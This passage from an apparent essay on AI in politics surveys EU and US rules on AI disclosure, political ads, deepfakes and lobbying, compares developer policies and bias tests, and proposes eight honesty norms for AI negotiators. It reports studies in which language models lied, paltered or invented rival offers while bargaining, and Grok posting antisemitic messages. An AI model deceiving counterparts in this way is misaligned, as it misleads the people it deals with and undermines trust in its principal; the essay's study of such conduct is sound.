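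The guidelines are not binding, and the provision they interpret, Article 50(1), concerns only whether people know they are talking to an AI. A court might therefore not enforce the part about the principal. That would be a loss in politics, because people who know only that they are talking to an AI may argue back less.

A campaign can leave out the label if a person properly reviews and sends each message. Having someone who could step in is not enough, so a bot that replies within 30 seconds would be very unlikely to qualify.

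The rule for drafting is lighter. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about politics must label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, and correcting the spelling isn't enough. A politician who carefully checks an AI-written article before publishing it under her name can therefore leave out the label.

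The rules also exempt AI systems that researchers build and use only for science. A covert experiment like the one on Reddit might qualify, although the European Commission says the usual research ethics standards still apply.

### Political advertising after Meta and Google left

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and state who paid for them and how much. According to the European Commission, targeted advertisements must also identify their intended audience. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* describes a provisional agreement that defines political advertising to include messages designed to influence legislation and work that a party does in-house. A property developer's paid campaign about a housing bill could qualify even when no election is approaching.

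The notices behind these labels will also record whether the advertiser used AI to choose or reach its audience. A public repository for these notices opened as a pilot on 12 October 2026, but publishers don't yet have to use it, as The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports.

The regulation's largest effect so far has been to drive the main sellers, Meta and Google, out of the EU market for political advertising. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the requirements "unworkable", and the company stopped carrying such advertisements on 6 October 2025. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that this hurt centrist parties. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements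 in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much.

These figures show which parties lost a tool they had used, but not how many votes it would have won them in the Saxony-Anhalt election of September 2026. Who Targets Me thinks the tool's absence mattered there. A few hundred advertisements that mentioned the main parties still got through in Saxony-Anhalt despite the ban. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same problem in Ireland, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by platforms during Hungary's April election.

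A platform can search its records for political advertisements, but it is much less likely to find persuasion in private conversations. Parties that can no longer buy advertisements have more reason to try to persuade people there.

### Calls, texts and deepfakes in the United States

American regulators have mostly applied older laws to AI. In January 2024, a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before using one to call their mobile phone. The commission later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the recording, $6 million.

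The rules for text messages are looser. The 1991 law restricts automatic dialling, but the commission decided in 2020 that this restriction doesn't cover texting systems in which a person sends each message by hand. This is probably one reason a human usually sends the opening text before an AI takes over.

Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot online to influence a vote with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity. A prosecutor has to prove that intent, and clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot is a complete defence. The law does not require the bot to identify the person or group it acts for.

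By the end of 2025, 28 states also had laws on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Most require a label, and some prohibit deceptive deepfakes close to an election. These laws are vulnerable to legal challenge. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms and the other because it violated free speech. Even those that survive would not cover a bot that persuades in writing without impersonating anyone.

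### Lobbyists and office-holders

Lobbying law depends on who counts as a lobbyist. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client and makes more than one lobbying contact. An organisation that lobbies for itself has to register only if it employs such a person and spends enough on lobbying. If a trade association let an AI write to every member of Congress, the staff member who approved the messages might count as the lobbyist. If nobody approved them, the association could argue that it employed no lobbyist.

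The EU's Transparency Register avoids much of this problem because it covers people and organisations that try to influence policy, whatever tools they use. An association that lobbied through an AI would be listed under its own name, but the entry might not show that officials had been corresponding with software.

No known constitution or statute lets a non-human hold political office. The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be a person at least 25 years old who has been a citizen for seven years. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. Albania's constitutional court found that the AI system Diella has no legal capacity.

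The law places far fewer limits on a human who does whatever an AI recommends. Victor Miller was able to run for mayor of Cheyenne under his own name while promising to obey VIC. European data protection law gives people some protection from fully automated decisions with legal effects, such as a refused benefit, but that protection is hard to use when a mayor signs each decision.

### What developers permit

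AI companies publish usage policies, which cover what customers may do with a model, and documents such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the model should behave. Companies revise both often, so a campaign needs to check the current version.

OpenAI has had the strictest usage policy. Its October 2025 version prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec was less restrictive and allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. The model could therefore write a speech that the customer wasn't allowed to use in a campaign.

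Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its rules in September 2025, narrowing a ban on all campaign and lobbying content to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Under its January 2026 constitution, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum and normally keep its opinions on contested issues to itself. A business can ask it for one-sided material, such as arguments for debate practice. Claude must not manipulate the people it talks to, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

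| Company | Campaigning and lobbying | Persuasion of chosen groups | The model's own opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibited | Prohibited if it exploits their characteristics | Objective by default |
| Anthropic | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Voter targeting prohibited | Normally withheld on contested issues |
| Google | No general ban, but no deceptive claims about democratic processes | No separate rule | Several viewpoints, unless the user asks for one |
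| Meta (Llama) | No general ban, but no disinformation | No separate rule | Aims to answer without favouring a side |

xAI has relied mainly on general rules against fraud and illegal conduct. Its treatment of opinions has also changed abruptly. In July 2025 it told its model Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Any party that used Grok at the time would have had its advocate's character changed twice in a week.

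OpenAI has sometimes enforced its ban. In January 2024 it suspended the start-up Delphi, which had used its technology to build a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But the models do little to enforce the ban. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 argued its assigned political side in every conversation, so the ban depends on OpenAI noticing who the customer is. The experiments don't prove that campaigns broke the rules in 2026, because they were run by researchers, and vendors rarely reveal which model they use.

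### Measuring even-handedness

Several companies test whether their models treat political sides alike. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other why the Republican approach is. Another AI judged whether the two answers were equally helpful.

| Model | Pairs with even-handed answers |
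|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter much, especially as Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge. All six models are also out of date. Llama 4's low score is more interesting, because Meta had reported good results for it. By Meta's count, Llama 4 declined to answer fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for its predecessor, and refused one side more than the other in less than 1% of cases. Both companies could be right, because a model that answers everybody can still write three careful paragraphs for one side and one perfunctory sentence for the other.

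OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted. It checked for five faults, including expressing political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day the company reported in 2025, that could be up to 250,000 answers a day.

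None of these tests measures whether a model is equally persuasive or equally accurate for both sides. In Lin and colleagues' study, models were less accurate when they supported right-leaning candidates. A model could pass Anthropic's test with two equally polished answers even if one contained more errors.

Some government contracts now also require even-handedness. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

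### Persuasion as a dangerous capability

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list abilities that could make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Developers disagree about whether to list persuasion. OpenAI included it in 2023, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and later rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it dropped the category and said it would handle persuasion risks through its Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

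In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. The category covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Neither it nor Anthropic's 2024 policy set a threshold for persuasion.

OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since these frameworks deal with catastrophes and persuading someone about a minimum wage isn't one. But the substitute is weak if the models don't refuse and the company can't reliably identify campaigns. The frameworks also matter less in Europe than they used to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the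 code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and the European Parliament explains that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### Open models, private talks and personal agents

Most developers can't enforce their rules on a campaign that downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy and run. Meta's terms may forbid disinformation, but Meta can't see what a party does with Llama on its own computers. EU law partly fills this gap, because open-source systems still have to meet its disclosure duties and a party that builds a chatbot for its own use counts as the provider. According to the European Commission, a company that published only the underlying model doesn't have these duties. But a regulator would have to learn about private messages from the voters who received them, and those voters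 may not know that an AI wrote them.

Private negotiations between agents have even fewer rules. The disclosure duty doesn't cover exchanges between machines whose results aren't meant for people. The European Commission does want agents to identify themselves to the people who instruct them at important steps, such as when they ask for approval, and this includes cases where they have relied on another AI's output. So before group A's councillors ratify a deal, they should learn that C's offer came from software. But this duty wouldn't require C's agent to keep its promises or tell the truth about what C would accept, and it wouldn't give group B a right to see the offers.

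The Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal use, so a resident who has an agent write to her council takes on none of them. The company that supplies the agent must still design it to disclose that it is an AI. The exemption doesn't cover people who act on behalf of a business, so a property developer who paid for a thousand agents to pose as residents couldn't rely on it. However, a council clerk would struggle to tell the developer's letters from those written by residents' own agents.

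Election law restricts personal agents more tightly. British voters, for example, may appoint a proxy to vote for them, but the proxy must be eligible to vote. An AI could recommend a choice in every contest, but a person would still have to cast the vote.

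## What norms should an AI follow when it advocates or negotiates?

The law leaves an AI broker largely free to bluff in private talks, so the party that uses one has to decide whether to allow bluffing. Many people who know politics well would say that the party has no choice, because politicians exaggerate their limits, hide offers from their partners and break promises when circumstances change. They would conclude that an AI must do these things to succeed, and that doing them well would make it corrupt.

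Some of this behaviour is less damning than it sounds, because it involves withholding information rather than lying. If a negotiator refuses to reveal the worst deal she would accept, the other side knows it is missing something and can make an offer or ask someone else. If she names a false figure, the other side doesn't know that anything is missing. It is harder to say whether politics also requires lies.

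### Dirty hands

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the idea to Machiavelli and credits its current popularity mostly to the political theorist Michael Walzer. In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal even though it is wrong. The candidate's supporters want him in particular to make it because he has scruples and won't do such things lightly.

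Utilitarians, who judge actions by their results, reply that if the deal does the most good, the candidate has done nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty. Walzer answers that people who break a moral rule for a good reason still act as though the rule applies. They offer excuses as well as justifications, and by making an excuse they admit fault. He concludes that a politician with dirty hands should pay a penalty, much as people who break the law in civil disobedience accept punishment. He thinks private anguish isn't enough, because it lets the leader choose his own punishment. Walzer admits that there is rarely anyone to impose the penalty.

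An AI negotiator has no career to lose, so it can't be punished for lying in the way a politician can. Even if a lie were justified, the politician who wanted it should therefore have to tell it herself, because she can be held accountable afterwards. This would not stop politicians from lying, but it would stop them from using an AI to lie with less risk to themselves.

### Can a role permit a lie?

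Lawyers and campaign strategists often defend sharp tactics by pointing to their job. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) argues that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions". He imagines a country called Badland, where people deceive and harm each other for their own gain. In a second country, Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, and the trustees commit the same deceptions on behalf of their clients. The victims are no better off in Roland, but its people are proud of doing their duty faithfully.

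A council in which every group had an AI broker could easily turn into Roland. Group B's leader could say she had never lied to anyone, and her software would only have followed instructions. Applbaum replies that a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, whether a hired killer or a hired liar makes it. If B's leader may not deceive group C, she can't gain the right to do so by delegating the job.

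People who expect a lie haven't agreed to it, just as people who lock their doors haven't agreed to burglary. This weakens another argument from defenders of bluffing, that everyone in politics expects it. Applbaum finds more promise in an argument from fair play, which holds that people who willingly benefit from a shared practice should accept its burdens. By this argument, poker players have little reason to complain about bluffs, and councillors who all exaggerate their limits, and all benefit from being able to, are in a fairly similar position. The residents whom an AI advocate messages are not, because they never joined the practice and have no chance to bluff in return. An AI therefore has even less excuse for deceiving voters than for deceiving rival negotiators.

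### Do honest negotiators do worse?

*Fifty Shades of Deception* (Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, 2018) reviews experiments in which human negotiators who lied got better deals than honest ones if the lie went undetected, but often got worse deals if it was discovered. People who learned they had been deceived made lower offers and rejected more of the liars' offers. In one experiment, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise to change and a series of trustworthy actions.

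Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, carries much the same risk. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues had pairs negotiate the sale of a property by online chat. The buyers knew a zoning change would soon make the land more valuable for commercial use. The researchers told some buyers to answer questions about their plans accurately, and others to say something true but evasive, such as that they had only ever built homes. Among sellers who faced evasive buyers, 83% wrongly believed the buyer planned to build homes, compared with 38% of the other sellers.

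Across the paper's experiments, negotiators who paltered, or misled with true statements, gained about as much as liars, but they reached deadlock more often than honest negotiators. People who discovered the deception trusted palterers about as little as liars, and judged paltering most harshly when it answered a direct question. Journals have retracted several other papers by one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, so independent researchers should try to replicate these results.

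The gains from lying look small in AI negotiations. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate with each other in cases adapted from business school courses, and used other models to judge when they lied. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, while Grok 4 still got competitive results with a rate of about 11%. When a model's lie rate exceeded its opponent's by one standard deviation, it got about 1.9 percentage points more of the available gains. This is only a correlation, and the models had no future dealings in which a lie could hurt them.

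Lying was also more common when the two sides negotiated only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% in these talks and 23% in talks that covered several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price depends on claims that are hard to check, such as costs or rival offers. Coalition talks usually cover many issues, which gives a broker more ways to gain honestly.

Misleading people doesn't guarantee a better price. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents running on the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice. In some trials, only one agent knew both sides' price limits. Another model scored that agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest. A score of 1 meant making claims that were technically true but misleading, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The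 better-informed agents averaged just over 1.

Yet the better-informed agents usually got the smaller share of the gains. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the better-informed seller, it got 29% of the available gains and the buyer got 70%. Better-informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible. The experiment had no honest agents for comparison, so it can't show that honesty would have earned more.

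When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model solely to maximize profit, it became a tougher and less honest negotiator. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. But when the researchers trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals with itself, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains. A party that trains its broker to win might therefore beat an untrained opponent but do badly once every party has done the same.

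A party can estimate roughly when a bluff would be worth the risk. If the bluff gains $g$ when it works and costs $L$ when the other side discovers it, it pays on average only when the chance of discovery is below

$$\frac{g}{g+L}$$

Suppose B would gain half a point by bluffing but lose a three-point deal with C if the bluff were exposed. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14%. If C would also refuse the next three deals of that size, $L$ rises to 12 and the threshold drops to 4%.

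An AI advocate is also much more likely to be caught in a lie if it repeats the lie to many people. If each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the lie, the chance of exposure over a thousand independent conversations is about 63%.

### Lawyers, lobbyists, diplomats and mediators

People who argue and bargain for a living already work under rules about honesty. In *Misplaced Fidelity*, Luban describes the standard view of the lawyer's role as partisanship, neutrality and non-accountability. On this view, lawyers take their client's side, don't judge the client's aims and aren't morally accountable for them. Even under this permissive view, lawyers aren't allowed to say whatever would help their client.

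| Profession and source of its rules | What they may keep private | What they must not do | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (American Bar Association's Model Rules) | The client's secrets, including the lowest settlement they would accept | Lie about important facts, although overstating what the client would settle for usually doesn't count | The client |
| Lobbyists (code of the EU's Transparency Register) | The client's strategy | Hide whom they work for, or give officials misleading information | The officials or legislators |
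| Diplomats (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties) | Their instructions and fallback positions | Obtain a treaty by fraud, which lets the deceived state escape it | Their government, often with parliament's approval |
| Mediators (US Model Standards of Conduct) | What each party tells them alone | Take sides, or pass on private information without permission | The parties |

A lawyer's partisanship only partly carries over to an AI. In court, a judge hears both sides and can penalise a lawyer who lies. Nobody plays that role in a private chat between a voter and a campaign bot, so the bot has to be fairer than a trial lawyer. A lawyer's non-accountability should not carry over at all, because the person who deployed the AI may be the only one anybody can hold responsible.

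The lawyers' exception for bluffing about limits is also doubtful for AI. It reflects what experienced negotiators expect, and Gaspar and colleagues report that people find such bluffs more acceptable than lies about facts. But many people who deal with a political AI won't know the convention. A model trained to bluff about limits might also learn to invent facts, as the AI prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment did.

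An AI advocate should say whom it represents, as lobbyists must. For an AI that brokers coalitions, the best model is the diplomat, who negotiates in detail but leaves the final decision to their government. An AI that speaks to thousands of people also needs someone to keep a record of what it told whom, because without one it cannot correct its mistakes. Such a record matters less for a lobbyist, who can phone an official they misinformed.

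### Eight norms

These duties and arguments support eight norms for an AI that advocates or negotiates:

1. Say that it is an AI and whom it acts for.
2. Assert nothing it believes to be false, and don't palter, but keep its principal's reservation point private.
3. Give reasons that people can check, at a pace that lets them.
4. Say compatible things to different audiences.
5. Promise only what its principal has authorised.
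6. Seek ratification of anything that would bind its principal.
7. Keep a record.
8. Refuse to help anyone subvert elections or the institutions that check people in power.

A campaign that discloses its use of AI will lose the voters who don't want to talk to a machine. Disclosure is most debatable when the person the AI represents has a good reason to hide their identity. Political writers have long used pseudonyms, as Madison and his co-authors did in the Federalist Papers, and a tenant who objects to her landlord's building plans may fear eviction. The tenant's agent could say that it is an AI acting for one resident who wants to remain anonymous, but it should not invent a name for her or pose as ten residents.

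It is debatable whether a language model believes anything, so in practice an honest AI should state as fact only what it can trace to a reliable source. It can still argue for a position it wouldn't choose, because listeners know it speaks for its principal. The main dispute is whether it may bluff about the reservation point, the worst deal its principal would accept. The philosopher Thomas Carson, quoted by Gaspar and colleagues, thinks people may usually misstate their position if they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same. This is a poor rule for AI negotiators, because two of them could each use the other's bluffing to justify their own.

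A negotiator that is honest about facts may give up a small share of the gains. When both sides keep their limits private, some good coalitions will also fail. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that applies when neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other. In general, no procedure that both sides would willingly join, and that gives neither a reason to lie, can guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes ahead.

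Holding an AI to a debater's speed and length made it about four points less persuasive, which gives a rough estimate of how much persuasiveness it would lose by arguing at a pace listeners can check. People may object that an AI shouldn't limit how much true information it gives, and a planning officer might want all 40 claims at once. The AI should start with a short answer and its sources, then let the listener ask for more.

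An advocate can send compatible messages that aren't identical, talking to tenants about rents and to commuters about buses, as long as neither group would feel misled by reading the other's message. A broker that follows this norm gives up some useful vagueness. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without making clear whether this meant all of them. The wording helped the resolution pass unanimously, and governments have argued about it ever since. An AI could propose similar wording if everyone knew that it left the question open, but it should not privately tell each side that the others have agreed to its reading.

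Limits on what an AI may promise slow it down, which can lose a deal close to a deadline. They also leave open who is liable when the AI exceeds them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a party could disown any promise it came to regret, no one could rely on what its AI agreed to. The party should therefore publish what its AI may agree to and honor any promise within those limits.

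Ratification can fail after months of work. President Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate refused to ratify it. Negotiators who fear this may hold back their best offers until the other side's principal is in the room. Small matters, such as the time of a meeting, may not need approval at all. A council could let its AI make minor decisions that are easy to reverse, leaving councillors more time to read important agreements.

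Recording negotiations makes people more careful about what they say, which helps accountability but discourages frank discussion. The convention that drafted the US Constitution met in secret, and Madison reportedly said later that it would never have agreed on a constitution in public. A reasonable compromise is to let each party see the record of its own conversations at any time, and to let a court or an agreed auditor see the rest in a dispute. Talks that could endanger someone's life may need stricter secrecy.

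The norm on elections is easy to apply when someone asks an AI to send voters the wrong polling date or help a mayor ignore a court order. It is harder to apply when officials use lawful powers. In February 2025 the British government postponed that May's elections for a year in nine areas of England because it planned to reorganise their councils. Opponents said this denied people a vote, while ministers said it would be wasteful to elect councillors to bodies that would soon be abolished. An AI could fairly help either side make its case openly, but it should refuse to help ministers conceal the decision or escape review by Parliament and the courts. A cautious model will sometimes also refuse tough but legitimate tactics, which will put its principal at a disadvantage.

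### An AI that acts for B

Suppose an AI is B's broker on the council of nine. B and C are close to trading their votes on the housing and the buses. The housing scheme is for 80 homes, but B's three councillors have privately told the AI they would accept 60. They have authorised it to discuss the trade with C and will vote on any agreement themselves.

C asks whether B would accept fewer homes.

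| Possible reply | May the AI give it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't discuss B's limits, but it will take any offer to B's councillors | Yes |
| B wants 80 homes because of the length of the housing waiting list | Yes, if this is a real reason and the figures are right |
| B will not accept fewer than 80 | No, because this is false |
| All three of B's councillors campaigned for 80 homes | Not as an answer to this question, even if it is true, because it suggests that they would refuse fewer |
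| Another group has offered B something better | No, because nobody has |

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes models that invented rival offers while bargaining, most prominently a small OpenAI model.

Refusing to discuss B's limits protects B only if the AI refuses every time. If the AI told C whenever B could not concede more, C could infer from a refusal that B could. The AI should therefore say at the start that it never discusses B's limits or its contacts with other groups.

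Suppose B's leader tells the AI to call 80 homes B's final offer. The AI should refuse if B's councillors would still accept 60. But the councillors can make the statement true by voting to reject anything below 80, and the AI can then tell C about the vote. C would have good reason to believe B, because B would be risking the whole deal. An honest AI negotiator can therefore still take a hard line, provided the party it represents means it.

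Next, A secretly offers to vote for the housing if B drops the buses, which would give B five points instead of three. The AI can't accept, because B has authorised it to discuss only the trade with C. It has to take the offer to B's councillors even if it thinks the offer is bad, just as a lawyer must tell a client about a settlement offer. It should also warn them that A could later join C to defeat the housing and leave B with nothing.

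If B hasn't ratified its trade with C, it is free to choose A. The AI may keep A's offer confidential and give its usual refusal if C asks about other groups. It must not keep C waiting by calling B's approval a formality. If B's councillors choose A, the AI should tell C, before C casts any votes because of the trade, that B has withdrawn.

If B has already ratified the trade, A is asking it to break a promise. The AI still reports the offer, and B's councillors can ask C to renegotiate or release them. If they decide instead to take A's offer and say nothing to C until the vote, the AI can't control how they vote, but it should refuse to reassure C and should tell C that it can no longer vouch for B's votes. American lawyers sometimes have to do something similar when a client has used their work to commit fraud. They resign and disown what they wrote, without necessarily revealing what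 the client told them.

C would probably guess what had happened and could approach A directly, and B might then lose the housing. Some parties would reasonably refuse to use a broker that could do this to them, because an agent that withdraws its principal's assurances is less loyal than most people want. But the same behaviour gives C a reason to believe the AI when it does vouch for B, so a party that intends to keep its promises could gain more from such a broker than it loses.

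These norms govern how the AI bargains, but following them doesn't guarantee a good result for the town. The AI should tell B's councillors that their trade with C would leave the council as a whole worse off, since they may care about the people A represents, but it should leave the decision to them.

### When the AI works for all three groups

If all three groups appoint the AI as their mediator, it has to give A's losses the same weight as the gains of B and C. It should disclose who chose it, who pays for it and what its developers trained it to achieve, because a mediator trained to get agreement on any terms may press the weakest group to give in. Unlike a broker, it should not argue that 80 homes, or any other number, is right, because that would be taking a side.

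The mediator will know more secrets than any broker. Suppose B privately tells the mediator that B needs at least 60 homes, and C privately says that C could tolerate up to 70. The mediator shouldn't disclose either figure, but its proposals could reveal them. If B knows that the mediator always proposes the midpoint, here 65, B can work out C's limit as 2 × 65 − 60 = 70. B also has a reason to exaggerate, since claiming to need 68 homes would raise the proposal to 69.

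Human mediators can partly protect the parties' limits by making one proposal and asking each party privately whether it would accept. If everyone says yes, the mediator announces an agreement. Otherwise, the mediator says only that there is no agreement, so nobody learns which parties were willing to accept. An AI could repeat this with 50 proposals in an afternoon, but the pattern of failures would gradually reveal those limits. The parties should agree in advance on a small number of rounds.

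A's secret offer to B is also harder for a mediator to handle. The mediator can carry the offer if all three groups have agreed to private meetings, because C would then know that such offers were possible. But if something the mediator said earlier led C to believe that its trade with B is safe, the mediator can't let C go on believing it. If it can't correct that belief without breaking A's confidence, it should suspend the talks and ask A for permission to tell C.

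A broker for B needs only five votes, but a mediator needs the consent of every group that appointed it. If A rejects every proposal, the mediator should report that it has failed. B and C can still pass both schemes without A, but they would have to arrange that majority themselves or through their own brokers.
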